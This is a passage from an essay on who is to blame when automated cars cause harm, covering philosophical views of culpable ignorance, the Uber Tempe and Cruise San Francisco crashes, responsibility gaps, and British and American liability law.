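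It can be hard to tell a careless team from one with a bad aim. If engineers spend months refining how smoothly a car brakes for its passengers but never measure how closely it passes cyclists, they have been careless only about cyclists. That selective carelessness is evidence of how much they care about each group, whatever they say they want.

### Control, foresight and alternatives

People usually blame somebody for a harm only if that person had some control over it, could have foreseen it, and had a better option they could reasonably have taken.

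Engineers choose what a car's training rewards, and their company chooses whether to release the car, where it may drive and how fast. The engineers don't choose what the trained car does at a particular junction, and often can't predict it. That unpredictability doesn't excuse the company, because it has full control over the decision to release a car without knowing how it will behave. Unpredictable software is a reason to test the car more or have it drive more slowly.

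Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how precisely we describe it. Anybody can predict that some people will cross a road where there is no crossing, even though nobody can predict that a particular woman will do so on a particular road at two minutes to ten. A designer needs to foresee only the kind of harm, in enough detail to take precautions. If designers had to foresee the exact events, every crash would count as unforeseeable, since no two are alike. But a description like "somebody may get hurt" is too broad to be useful, because it is true of every car and doesn't help a designer decide what to change.

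If a company fixes its software after a crash, the fix was possible, but it may not have been obvious or affordable beforehand. What the company knew and could do at the time is better evidence of whether it failed morally.

### Does ignorance excuse a designer?

A careless designer typically doesn't know that the target is dangerous. The philosopher Gideon Rosen argues that such ignorance is an excuse unless it is the person's own fault. Suppose an engineer sets a low weight because she doesn't know that it will make the car pass cyclists closely. She is to blame for the result only if she is to blame for not knowing. Perhaps she skipped a test in which she would have seen the problem. But if she didn't realise that the test was necessary, we have to ask whether she was to blame for that too. These questions end only when we find a moment when she did something she knew was wrong, such as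 skipping the test to leave early while believing that she ought to stay. If there was no such moment, she is blameless. Rosen thinks such moments are hard to identify, so we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame.

Under this view, many designers escape blame. A team that never thinks about cyclists would not be at fault, but a team that worries about them, knowingly skips one test and feels guilty would be.

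William FitzPatrick replies that people can be to blame for their ignorance without ever knowingly doing wrong. They are to blame if others could reasonably have expected them to find out, given their abilities and opportunities, and they failed to because they indulged a vice such as overconfidence, laziness or contempt for other people's opinions. An engineer who has test data and colleagues who cycle to work could easily learn how closely the car passes cyclists. If she dismisses her colleagues' worries because she trusts her own judgement, then on FitzPatrick's view, we can blame her.

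Rosen could ask why it is reasonable to expect a designer to check a number if she saw no reason to. It is reasonable because checking is part of the job she accepted, and she knows that a whole fleet will repeat her mistakes. For the same reason, designers may satisfy even Rosen's condition more often than other people. An engineer who knows she ought to test every number that affects safety, but doesn't test one of them, has knowingly done wrong even if she has no idea what the test would have found.

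Elizabeth Harman argues that ignorance of morality does not excuse wrongdoing, though ignorance of facts may. An engineer who doesn't know how closely the car passes cyclists may therefore have an excuse. An engineer who knows this but sincerely believes that frightening cyclists doesn't matter has none, because the belief itself shows too little concern for them. Harman thinks this is true even if the engineer reached the belief by careful reflection.

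Her view need not imply that the team that chose 1.5 metres was at fault, even if two metres was the right answer. That team would then have been ignorant about morality too, but it took the cyclists' fear seriously and weighed it against other people's claims, so its mistake need not show too little concern for the cyclists.

The table shows when each view would blame the four teams.

| | Rosen: a knowing wrong at some point | FitzPatrick: failing a reasonable expectation | Harman: too little concern for what matters |
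|---|---|---|---|
| Bad aim | Only if the team knew that it was wrong | Yes, if the team could have known better | Yes |
| Careless encoding | Only if the team knowingly neglected something | Yes | If the carelessness shows too little concern |
| Honest surprise | No | No | No |
| Reasonable choice | No | No | No, if the team took everyone's interests seriously |

FitzPatrick's standard is the easiest to apply to companies, because their records often show what employees could have found out but rarely what those employees privately knew or cared about.

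### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had modified to drive itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing the car with an employee behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives enough detail to separate three kinds of fault.

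The car's perception failed first. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. Gentle braking from that moment, at less than 2 metres per second squared, would have stopped the car in time. But the software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it would not have predicted that she would cross, because Uber's software assigned the goal of crossing only to pedestrians near a crosswalk.

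The fault in the target began to affect the car's behaviour 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the software recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed the car not to brake for one second in any emergency that required hard braking. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber said it was worried about false alarms making the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. After that second, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. These rules put no value on making an unavoidable crash less severe, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

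The one-second delay was only part of the problem, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation that ignores brake lag, a car that braked at once under this limit would still have hit her at more than 30 miles per hour. Under the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20, with about a third of the energy.

Oversight failed as well. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the employees in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere.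 In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The NTSB does not assign blame, but its findings are relevant to all three conditions for blame. Uber controlled the braking rules. It could foresee people crossing outside crosswalks, because it trained its operators to look out for them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. It could also foresee distracted operators, because it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

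It is less clear whether Uber had a reasonable alternative. After the crash, it removed the delay, let the car brake hard to soften a collision, and kept Volvo's system switched on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at up to 25 miles per hour. This doesn't show that it could safely have removed the delay at 45, although testing at 25 was also an alternative before the crash.

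The design's worst feature is that it relied on the operator to act during a second in which the car did nothing, yet gave no warning when that second began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. In an analysis that the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) published after a crash of its own, engineers from the consulting firm Exponent put attentive drivers' average reaction to an expected hazard at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. An operator who was watching the road would probably have seen the woman earlier and avoided the crash or made it less severe. But an operator who first noticed the danger when the delay began could hardly have reacted before it ended.

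This looks like careless encoding. Uber had a legitimate reason to limit false alarms, since a car that brakes violently for nothing can also cause a crash. The NTSB accepts that a brief delay may be reasonable in a system under development. But Uber relied on a human to provide the protection that the delay removed, without making sure that a human could. On FitzPatrick's view, that is enough for blame. On Rosen's view, we could blame someone at Uber only if we knew that they saw the problem and knowingly let it pass, which the official account doesn't establish. Harman would blame anyone who left out jaywalkers in the belief that they deserved less protection, but the NTSB doesn't report that anybody at Uber believed this.

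### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco was crossing against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She was seriously injured.

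The first collision raises a question about driving style. While the woman was crossing the taxi's lane, before the Nissan hit her, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour because its software predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, considers this inconsistent with Californian law. The passage he quotes requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed or take other action to keep the pedestrian safe, so the legal point is arguable. But a car that accelerates towards somebody because of a prediction has less time to react if the prediction is wrong.

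The taxi was also slow to respond. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided the woman completely by braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she landed in its lane, but it didn't send the command to brake until 0.25 seconds before. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. That may excuse a human driver, but it is a weaker excuse for a machine that doesn't need a second to react.

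Perception errors contributed to the dragging. The software located the woman incorrectly and classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the software didn't detect this because of an error in its map. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the taxi's cameras throughout, but the software didn't track them.

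Cruise's software had trouble recognising her as a pedestrian, but according to the analysis that Cruise published, this made no difference to the pullover, because after a collision the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. Cruise had therefore built a car that could set off on its own after a side collision with a person, which is a fault in the target. Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

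Cruise had a reasonable purpose, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. Koopman conjectures that criticism of stranded robotaxis led designers to favour moving off quickly. He recommends that a car wait briefly after a collision so that remote staff can look. In this case, they had connected within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening, but the taxi was already moving.

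Waiting would have cost very little. If a car blocks 20 people for 30 seconds after a collision, they lose ten minutes in total, worth about $3.33 at $20 an hour. At the $11.6 million value of a statistical life used earlier, the wait would be worthwhile if it prevented at least one death per 3.5 million collisions.

After the crash, Cruise employees used terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the taxi could have tracked the woman. The sequence of events was bizarre, but to design a safe pullover, engineers only needed to foresee that somebody might be lying under a car that had just hit them, not that a Nissan would be involved. Cruise described the danger in similarly general terms when it recalled 950 cars. Its recall notice, which NHTSA quotes, refers to a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

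So this too looks like careless encoding, and FitzPatrick's view would support blaming the designers if they dismissed the danger out of overconfidence. The employees' remarks are weak evidence that they did, because people defending their work after a crash may say things they didn't think while designing it.

Cruise's dealings with regulators were a separate failure. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day, but Cruise didn't explain it to the state and federal regulators it met. It relied on a video, which some of them probably couldn't see properly because of poor internet connections. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, criticised Cruise's leadership but found no proof that the company had meant to mislead anyone. The firm's clients included Cruise's owner, General Motors, and Smith (2024) points out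 that its report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise's failure with regulators doesn't show that the pullover rule was careless, because a completely candid company could have written the same rule.

### Two careless teams and one death

Suppose two teams release cars with the same careless weights. Each fleet drives 10 million kilometres, and the fault kills one person per 10 million kilometres on average. The chance that a given fleet kills nobody is

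e^(−1) ≈ 37 per cent

In nearly half of such pairs, one team's cars will have killed somebody and the other's won't. Most people would blame the first team more, although only chance separates the two. We think people are to blame only for what they control, but we also blame them more when things happen to turn out badly. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called this problem moral luck.

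Both teams made the same choice for the same reasons, so they seem equally blameworthy. We may judge people by results because a death often reveals carelessness that nobody had noticed, but here we already know that the teams were equally careless. The team whose car killed somebody does owe the family an honest account and compensation, and its members will probably feel a regret that the other team doesn't. Both teams can still deserve the same degree of blame even though, as the family might object, only one is to blame for a death.

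Luck matters less as fleets grow. If each fleet drives 100 million kilometres, the fault will kill ten people on average, and the chance that it kills nobody falls to about one in 22,000. The company still can't predict who will die or when, but it can hardly call the deaths bad luck.

Chance also affected the harm in San Francisco. The taxi stopped after 6 metres because one of its wheels was slipping, which its software treated as a malfunction. It might otherwise have dragged the woman up to 30 metres. Her injuries could then have been much worse, but Cruise's pullover rule would have been no more careless. Regulators therefore shouldn't judge a target by the injuries it has caused so far, and they have as much reason to correct the lucky team's cars as the unlucky team's.

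### If no target is correct, can any be wrong?

Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward function serves the interests of the people it affects. They also expect manufacturers to differ in how much weight they give each group's interests, and regions to differ in values and driving culture. One could conclude that reward functions have no correct target, so no company can get one wrong.

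A choice can be wrong even when there is no single correct choice. There is no single correct prison sentence for theft, but life imprisonment for stealing a loaf of bread is wrong. In the narrow street example, each second close to a cyclist counts as much as w seconds of delay. Suppose every serious moral view implies a value of w between 4 and 20. People who favour 12 can't show that a team that chose 8 has failed morally. But a team that chose 0.5 is wrong on all of these views, and we can say so without deciding which view is right. More generally, a target is wrong if the team could have chosen another that is better on every serious view.

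Uber's rule against braking hard once a crash was unavoidable comes close to failing this test. If a car has confirmed that it will hit somebody, hitting them more slowly reduces the total harm, helps the person who is worst off and narrows the gap between that person and the passenger. A defender of the rule would have to argue that the software couldn't tell real emergencies from false ones. That is a factual claim rather than a moral one, and Uber could have tested it.

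Someone still has to decide which views are serious, and popularity can't be the only test. Knox and colleagues propose checking that a reward function ranks drives as people do. This catches obvious errors, but most drivers in a city might agree that jaywalkers deserve whatever happens to them. The holder of a serious view should at least be able to defend it to the people who bear the risk. A w of 0.5 is easy to classify, but the boundary will be vague, so some other values will be hard.

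Careless encoding can be a failure even if there are no moral truths, because we can judge a team by its own aims. A team that wanted to protect cyclists has failed if it built a car that endangers them. A sceptic about moral truths who denies that this failure is a moral one must also deny that drunk drivers do anything morally wrong, so the argument doesn't excuse designers of reward functions in particular.

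### Can the car itself fail morally?

A human driver who felt the impact in San Francisco and drove on would have shown appalling disregard for the woman under the car. The taxi also drove on, but its software had no understanding of what a person is or why dragging one is terrible, so it was malfunctioning, as a collapsing bridge does, rather than showing disregard for her.

A car doesn't seem blameworthy for its weights, even if they play the part of a person's concerns. The case for blaming it is that a car that gives no weight to cyclists' fear treats them as a callous driver would, and on Harman's view too little concern is exactly what makes a person blameworthy. People also don't choose the upbringing that shaped their concerns. But people can come to understand why fear matters, listen to a cyclist's complaint and decide to drive differently. A car's weights change only when engineers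 change them or retrain the software, and people choose the training target. Repairing the car would also achieve anything that punishing it could.

A future machine that could understand moral criticism and change because of it might itself be to blame for what it does. Its makers would still be to blame too, just as an employee's guilt doesn't excuse an employer who gave reckless instructions.

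With today's cars, talking about the machine's mistakes can hide human choices. Uber's car misclassified the woman for more than four seconds, but in the last 1.2 seconds it detected the danger and did what Uber had programmed it to do.

### What due care requires

Nobody can prove that a target is correct, so designers have to be judged on how carefully they choose and check it. The larger the fleet, the more care they owe. If five engineers spend a week examining one weight, at $100 an hour each, the work costs $20,000. Even in purely financial terms, that is worthwhile if it has a 1 in 580 chance of preventing one death over the life of the fleet.

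Designers should write down why they chose each important weight and rule. Knox and colleagues ask researchers to do this in their papers because doing so may reveal problems. If Uber's designers had written down their reason for the one-second delay, they would have had to mention that the operator could take over. A reviewer could then have asked how long an operator needs to react and what would alert them. People outside the company should also be able to read the reasons. Cruise had documents that justified its criteria for where a car could pull over, but the justifications are blacked out in the public version of Exponent's analysis.

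Designers should also work out what risks their numbers accept, as in the earlier calculation of how many kilometres of driving make up for one crash. They can test rules by working through what the car would do in a specific situation. For example, if a person is walking across the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 43 miles per hour, Uber's rules have the car do nothing for a second and then slow down gently, a problem that anyone who worked through the case would have seen.

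These tests should assume that perception sometimes fails. A rule for pulling over may be harmless if the car always knows where everybody is, but terrible if it doesn't. Koopman therefore recommends that a car stay where it is after a collision until it is certain where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who may be underneath it. He also warns developers not to let their sense of which situations are realistic override methodical safety work.

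Companies should consult the people who bear the risk and the people who deal with the consequences. A company that hears mainly from angry drivers stuck behind its cars will mostly learn that its cars should move off sooner. Firefighters could have told Cruise what an injured person under a car needs. When emergency crews reached the taxi in San Francisco, they asked Cruise's remote staff not to move it.

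After release, designers have to look for harm and correct the target when they find it. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash. It resumed nine months later with new braking rules and two employees in each car. It had also set up a safety department independent of the developers, and any employee could now ask for testing to stop over a safety concern.

Cruise kept its fleet running after the crash. Its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointed to the cars' overall safety record, according to Koopman. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, and Cruise recalled the software two weeks after that. A good overall record can justify keeping a fleet on the road despite a rare fault, but not leaving the fault in place when it could easily be contained. Cruise could have required its remote staff to approve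 any movement after a collision. Its leaders knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash, so from then on they could not plead ignorance of what the pullover rule could do.

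## Who is to blame when many people shaped the behaviour?

Uber's engineers wrote the rule that delayed its car's braking by a second. When a network learns a driving style, no one writes that style as rules, and hundreds of people who never met may have influenced it.

### How a car comes to pass cyclists at one metre

Suppose an automated taxi in Britain passes a cyclist at 20 miles per hour and leaves a gap of one metre, although the Highway Code advises at least 1.5 metres. The cyclist wobbles, falls and breaks her wrist. The developer had trained the car on recordings of human drivers and then refined it with reinforcement learning. Several groups of people had each reduced the gap a little.

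| Who | What they did | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded drivers | Passed cyclists at about 1.35 metres | −15 cm |
| Labellers | Marked clips of drivers who hung back as "hesitant", so the developer left them out of the training data | −10 cm |
| Engineers | Gave closeness to cyclists a low weight in the reward function | −10 cm |
| Managers | Asked for trips to be 3 per cent shorter | −10 cm |
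| Passenger | Chose the fastest driving profile | −5 cm |
| Regulators | Approved the car without checking how closely it passes | None, but a required minimum would have prevented the pass |

The effects of real training don't add together this simply, but the example shows why blame is hard to assign. Suppose the cyclist would have fallen at any distance below 1.2 metres. If the recorded drivers had left more room and everything else had stayed the same, the gap would have been 1.15 metres and she would still have fallen. The labellers, engineers, managers and passenger each reduced the gap by less than the drivers did, so the same is true of them. Each of these people can truthfully say that the accident would have happened without their contribution.

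Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar chain behind a single automated car, including the person in the car, the carmaker, its software suppliers, other drivers whose data the software learned from, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers. They point out that bureaucracies and corporations caused this problem long before machines could learn. Learning software makes the problem worse because the software's behaviour is harder to predict and explain.

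"It would have happened anyway" is a poor excuse when everyone involved can use it. The people in the table also had very different amounts of power. A recorded driver could change only her own driving, and may not have known that a car would copy it. The engineers could have measured how closely the finished car passed cyclists and raised the weight until the car left 1.5 metres, whatever the recordings contained. The managers could have delayed the release until the engineers had done this. Most of the blame belongs to the people who could have seen the combined result and corrected it. The passenger deserves a little blame, because anyone who picks the fastest profile knows that the car will give up something to save time, though the app didn't say what.

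### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that there may be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does, because people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual divides responsibility between manufacturer and user. If somebody burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which it can't justly hold anyone responsible.

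In one of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a child and injures him. Matthias asks whether anybody is responsible, since the dog taught itself to gallop. But somebody gave the dog a target that apparently counted battery life and left out the danger to children. The maker could have foreseen that a robot experimenting with its gait in a family's living room might knock somebody over, even without predicting the gallop.

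The argument also applies less well to automated cars than to machines that keep learning while in use. Waymo, for example, puts revised software through simulation and a safety review, so its engineers can examine a driving style before releasing it. Matthias replies that nobody can read what a neural network has learned, and that engineers can only give it test cases and watch. But watching is enough to measure passing distance. If a car leaves less than a metre in 500 of 10,000 simulated passes, and the simulation is realistic, its developer knows that this happens about 5 per cent of the time, to within half a percentage point.

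Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't rule out a particular mistake by a machine. That objection is fair for freak events, but a driving style is a statistical pattern, so a developer can know that one pass in 20 will be too close without knowing which cyclist it will frighten. The remaining responsibility gap covers surprises such as the motorcyclists in the previous section, who overtook through the space that a considerate car had left.

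### Assigning duties in advance

One reply to Matthias is that a responsibility gap appears only when nobody has assigned the relevant duties beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give an example from aviation. Airliners carry systems that steer them away from other aircraft, and pilots normally defer to these in a split-second emergency. A pilot therefore has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to. If he could have checked but didn't, and the system later keeps him from avoiding a collision, he may be responsible for the collision. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

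Making one person responsible works well for a driving style that nobody wrote down. A company can make one engineer responsible for how closely its cars pass cyclists. She needs to measure that distance before each release and have the authority to stop a release that fails, but she doesn't have to work out whether the habit came from the recordings or the reward function.

A company can assign specific duties only for behaviour it has thought of. It may assign someone to check passing distances without having considered whether its cars cut in on older drivers more often than on others. A general duty to look for harm and follow up complaints would cover some of what the specific duties miss.

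A person who is given a duty must also be able to carry it out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object to a proposal that military commanders can stay in control of autonomous weapons by following NATO's targeting procedures, because a commander who follows them may still be unable to judge what a complicated weapon will do. Similarly, making an engineer officially responsible for passing distance only creates a convenient person to blame if the engineer can't see the test data or delay a release.

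### Blaming the company

It may also be reasonable to blame the company itself. In the example, perhaps no employee knew how the recordings, labels, weights and trip-time goal would combine. But the company had all of them and could have worked out their combined effect or measured it. FitzPatrick blames people for failing to learn what others could reasonably expect them to find out. On that view, the company would be at fault even if each employee had an excuse. A company can also change its goals in response to criticism, which the car cannot do.

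A company can be to blame even though it doesn't suffer from blame as a person does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote a description of companies as having "no soul to blame and no body to kick". A fine falls on shareholders, and the manager who asked for shorter trips may have left with a bonus, which is a good reason to investigate the managers as well as the company.

Blaming a company is harder when several were involved. If a carmaker bought the trained network from one supplier, which bought the labels from another, no organisation had all the information. But the carmaker could still have measured how the finished car behaved, so buying the network doesn't excuse it for putting the car on the road.

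### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their own answer from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments want humans to keep "meaningful human control". They set two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires that the machine's behaviour respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it would change if those reasons or the facts changed. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the machine can understand its abilities and effects, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible.

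One example used to explain tracking is software that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but did it by looking for snow in the background. A car could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the recorded drivers left cyclists plenty of room on wide roads, where people drive down the middle of the lane anyway. A network trained on them might leave 1.6 metres in every test on a wide road without responding to cyclists at all, and then pass very close to one on a narrow road. Engineers can detect this by changing one thing at a time in simulation. If the car takes the same path when they remove the cyclist or replace her with a wobbling child, it isn't tracking anyone's reasons for leaving room.

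Tracking also depends on whose reasons matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think an automated car should always obey traffic rules and sometimes follow unwritten conventions that serve road users' interests, but need not follow an individual driver's peculiar interpretation of them. On this view, the car should respond to a cyclist's need for room and not to a recorded driver's impatience. But they accept that a machine can be under human control and still pursue a bad goal. If managers knowingly choose close passes to save time, they control the car and are to blame for how they use that control.

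A company can fail the tracing condition even if its employees collectively know everything they need to. Suppose the engineers know that the car passes cyclists at one metre, but think the managers should judge whether this is acceptable. The managers accept responsibility for the fleet, but believe that it leaves 1.5 metres. Nobody both understands the behaviour and feels answerable for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders. In the car's case, a developer could easily close the gap by showing the passing distances to the person who approves each release.

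This reply is the most useful for a learned driving style, because a company can act on it before anyone gets hurt. Someone can understand how a car usually passes a cyclist, even though nobody can foresee everything the car will do. But the reply doesn't settle how to divide the blame afterwards, and understanding a neural network is a matter of degree.

### Who answers for the driving in the United States

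For driver-assistance systems, American regulators hold the person in the driver's seat responsible for how the car drives. Shepardson reported that they took this position even on the "Mad Max" profile, which Tesla designed.

That is reasonable when the driver can see what the car is doing and has time to correct it, but in a close pass he may not have time. A car doing 30 miles per hour gains about 8 metres a second on a cyclist doing 12. If it is 10 metres behind her when the driver first sees that it isn't pulling out far enough, it will reach her in about 1.2 seconds. A driver who trusted the car to leave enough room could easily need that long to react. The driver bears some of the blame, because he chose the profile and could have changed it after an earlier close pass, but he can't fully control a driving style he didn't design.

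The driver is responsible for the traffic offence, but the maker may also be responsible for the design. NHTSA is investigating Tesla's software for a possible safety defect, which it defines to include failing to warn the driver adequately about what the car is going to do. It asked Tesla how long after detecting a problem each alert appears. If Tesla doesn't answer properly, it could face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million. But defect investigations take years and look for dangers to safety, so a habit of passing cyclists a little too closely might never prompt one.

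A recent crash shows why both kinds of responsibility are necessary. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of a Californian freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. According to Digital Trends, the driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged, but investigators had not independently confirmed this. The highway patrol said driver assistance does not relieve drivers of responsibility. If the driver's account is true, he was at fault, but Tesla would still have to explain why the car kept going with nobody awake to supervise it.

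### Who will answer in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each authorised car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or software developer, which must make sure that the car continues to drive safely and legally. According to an overview of the Act on Mondaq, a legal news site, the entity is responsible for how the car drives while an authorised feature is engaged. The person in the driving seat, known as the user in charge, isn't liable for it. This immunity doesn't cover tampering with the technology, and it ends if the car asks the person to take over and they don't do so within a set period.

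A person who chose a fast profile that the company offered would presumably keep the immunity, since choosing it isn't tampering. The entity would then be responsible for close passes, whichever employee or recorded driver the behaviour came from. This is fair because the entity can measure and change how its cars pass cyclists.

The Act also lets the government require companies to name an individual responsible for the information they provide. If the company gives false safety information, that person may have committed an offence too, unless they took due care. This resembles the tracing condition, but the named person is responsible for what the company discloses, not for a car that passes too closely.

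Regulators will have a part as well. Under the draft safety principles, cars should be "considerate around" cyclists and other vulnerable people. Clinch and Chamberlayne report in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that officials may also use the principles to judge collisions and decide on sanctions. Both writers argued for stronger wording, and the cyclist's case supports them, because a company could claim that one metre was considerate.

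As of November 2026, most of this is still a plan. Many provisions of the Act are not yet in force, and the government intends to have the full set of regulations ready in late 2027.

| Situation | Who answers for how the car drives | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance in the United States | The driver, with the maker answerable for defects | In force |
| Robotaxi with a safety driver in Britain | The safety driver or a company, depending on who was negligent or what failed | Existing law |
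| Authorised car with a user in charge in Britain | The authorised entity | Planned |
| Authorised car without a user in charge in Britain | The authorised entity, with a licensed operator to detect and resolve problems during trips | Planned |

The Act's protection for users won't apply to driver assistance, so people will need to know which kind of car they are in. The Act makes it an offence to market a car as self-driving if it isn't authorised. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that Tesla has renamed Full Self-Driving as "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, where it is seeking approval. The new name makes it clearer to drivers who has to watch the road.

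### Paying the cyclist without settling who did wrong

The cyclist with the broken wrist needs money before anyone can work out how much each contributor in the table is to blame. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, in force since 2021, requires the insurer to pay if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself on a public road. This is strict liability: the victim doesn't have to prove that anybody was negligent. A court can reduce the payment if she was partly at fault. If her claim is worth £20,000 and she was a quarter responsible, she gets £15,000. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever else was responsible.

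The law has a gap, however. Since 3 September 2026, people in London have been able to book rides through Uber in cars driven by Wayve's software, with a safety driver ready to intervene. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) argues that strict liability probably doesn't apply to these cars, because a human has to monitor them. A cyclist hurt by one might have to prove that the safety driver was negligent or that the software was defective. Proving that a learned driving style is defective could require the car's logs and perhaps its test results. The government could close this gap by extending strict liability to supervised trials, since a cyclist's injuries are just as serious whether or not somebody was watching the road.

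Even where strict liability applies, the insurer will need data to show whether the software or a person was driving. Access to that data is one of the issues the government has yet to settle, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Strict liability also covers cases where nobody did anything wrong. Matthias himself notes that societies use insurance and taxes to spread the cost of accidents that are no one's fault. So even if responsibility gaps exist, victims can still be compensated.

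Compensation can't replace blame, though, partly because the two divide differently. Two companies that share the £15,000 equally pay £7,500 each, but two managers who agree to ignore cyclists' complaints may each be just as much to blame as if they had done it alone.

A company can also treat compensation as an ordinary expense. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million kilometres a year, and its close passes injure one cyclist per million kilometres at an average cost of £20,000. The company or its insurer pays £200,000 a year, or 2p per kilometre. If the shorter trips earn the company an extra 3p per kilometre, it makes money by continuing to pass cyclists closely. When people blame the company, they are saying it should stop, whether or not it can afford to pay.

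The cyclist may also want an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat having no explanation as a separate gap from having no one to blame, because people can owe each other reasons even when nobody is at fault. Here the honest explanation might be that the car copied impatient drivers and nobody measured the result. A company that has to say this publicly will find it harder to leave the passing distance at one metre.
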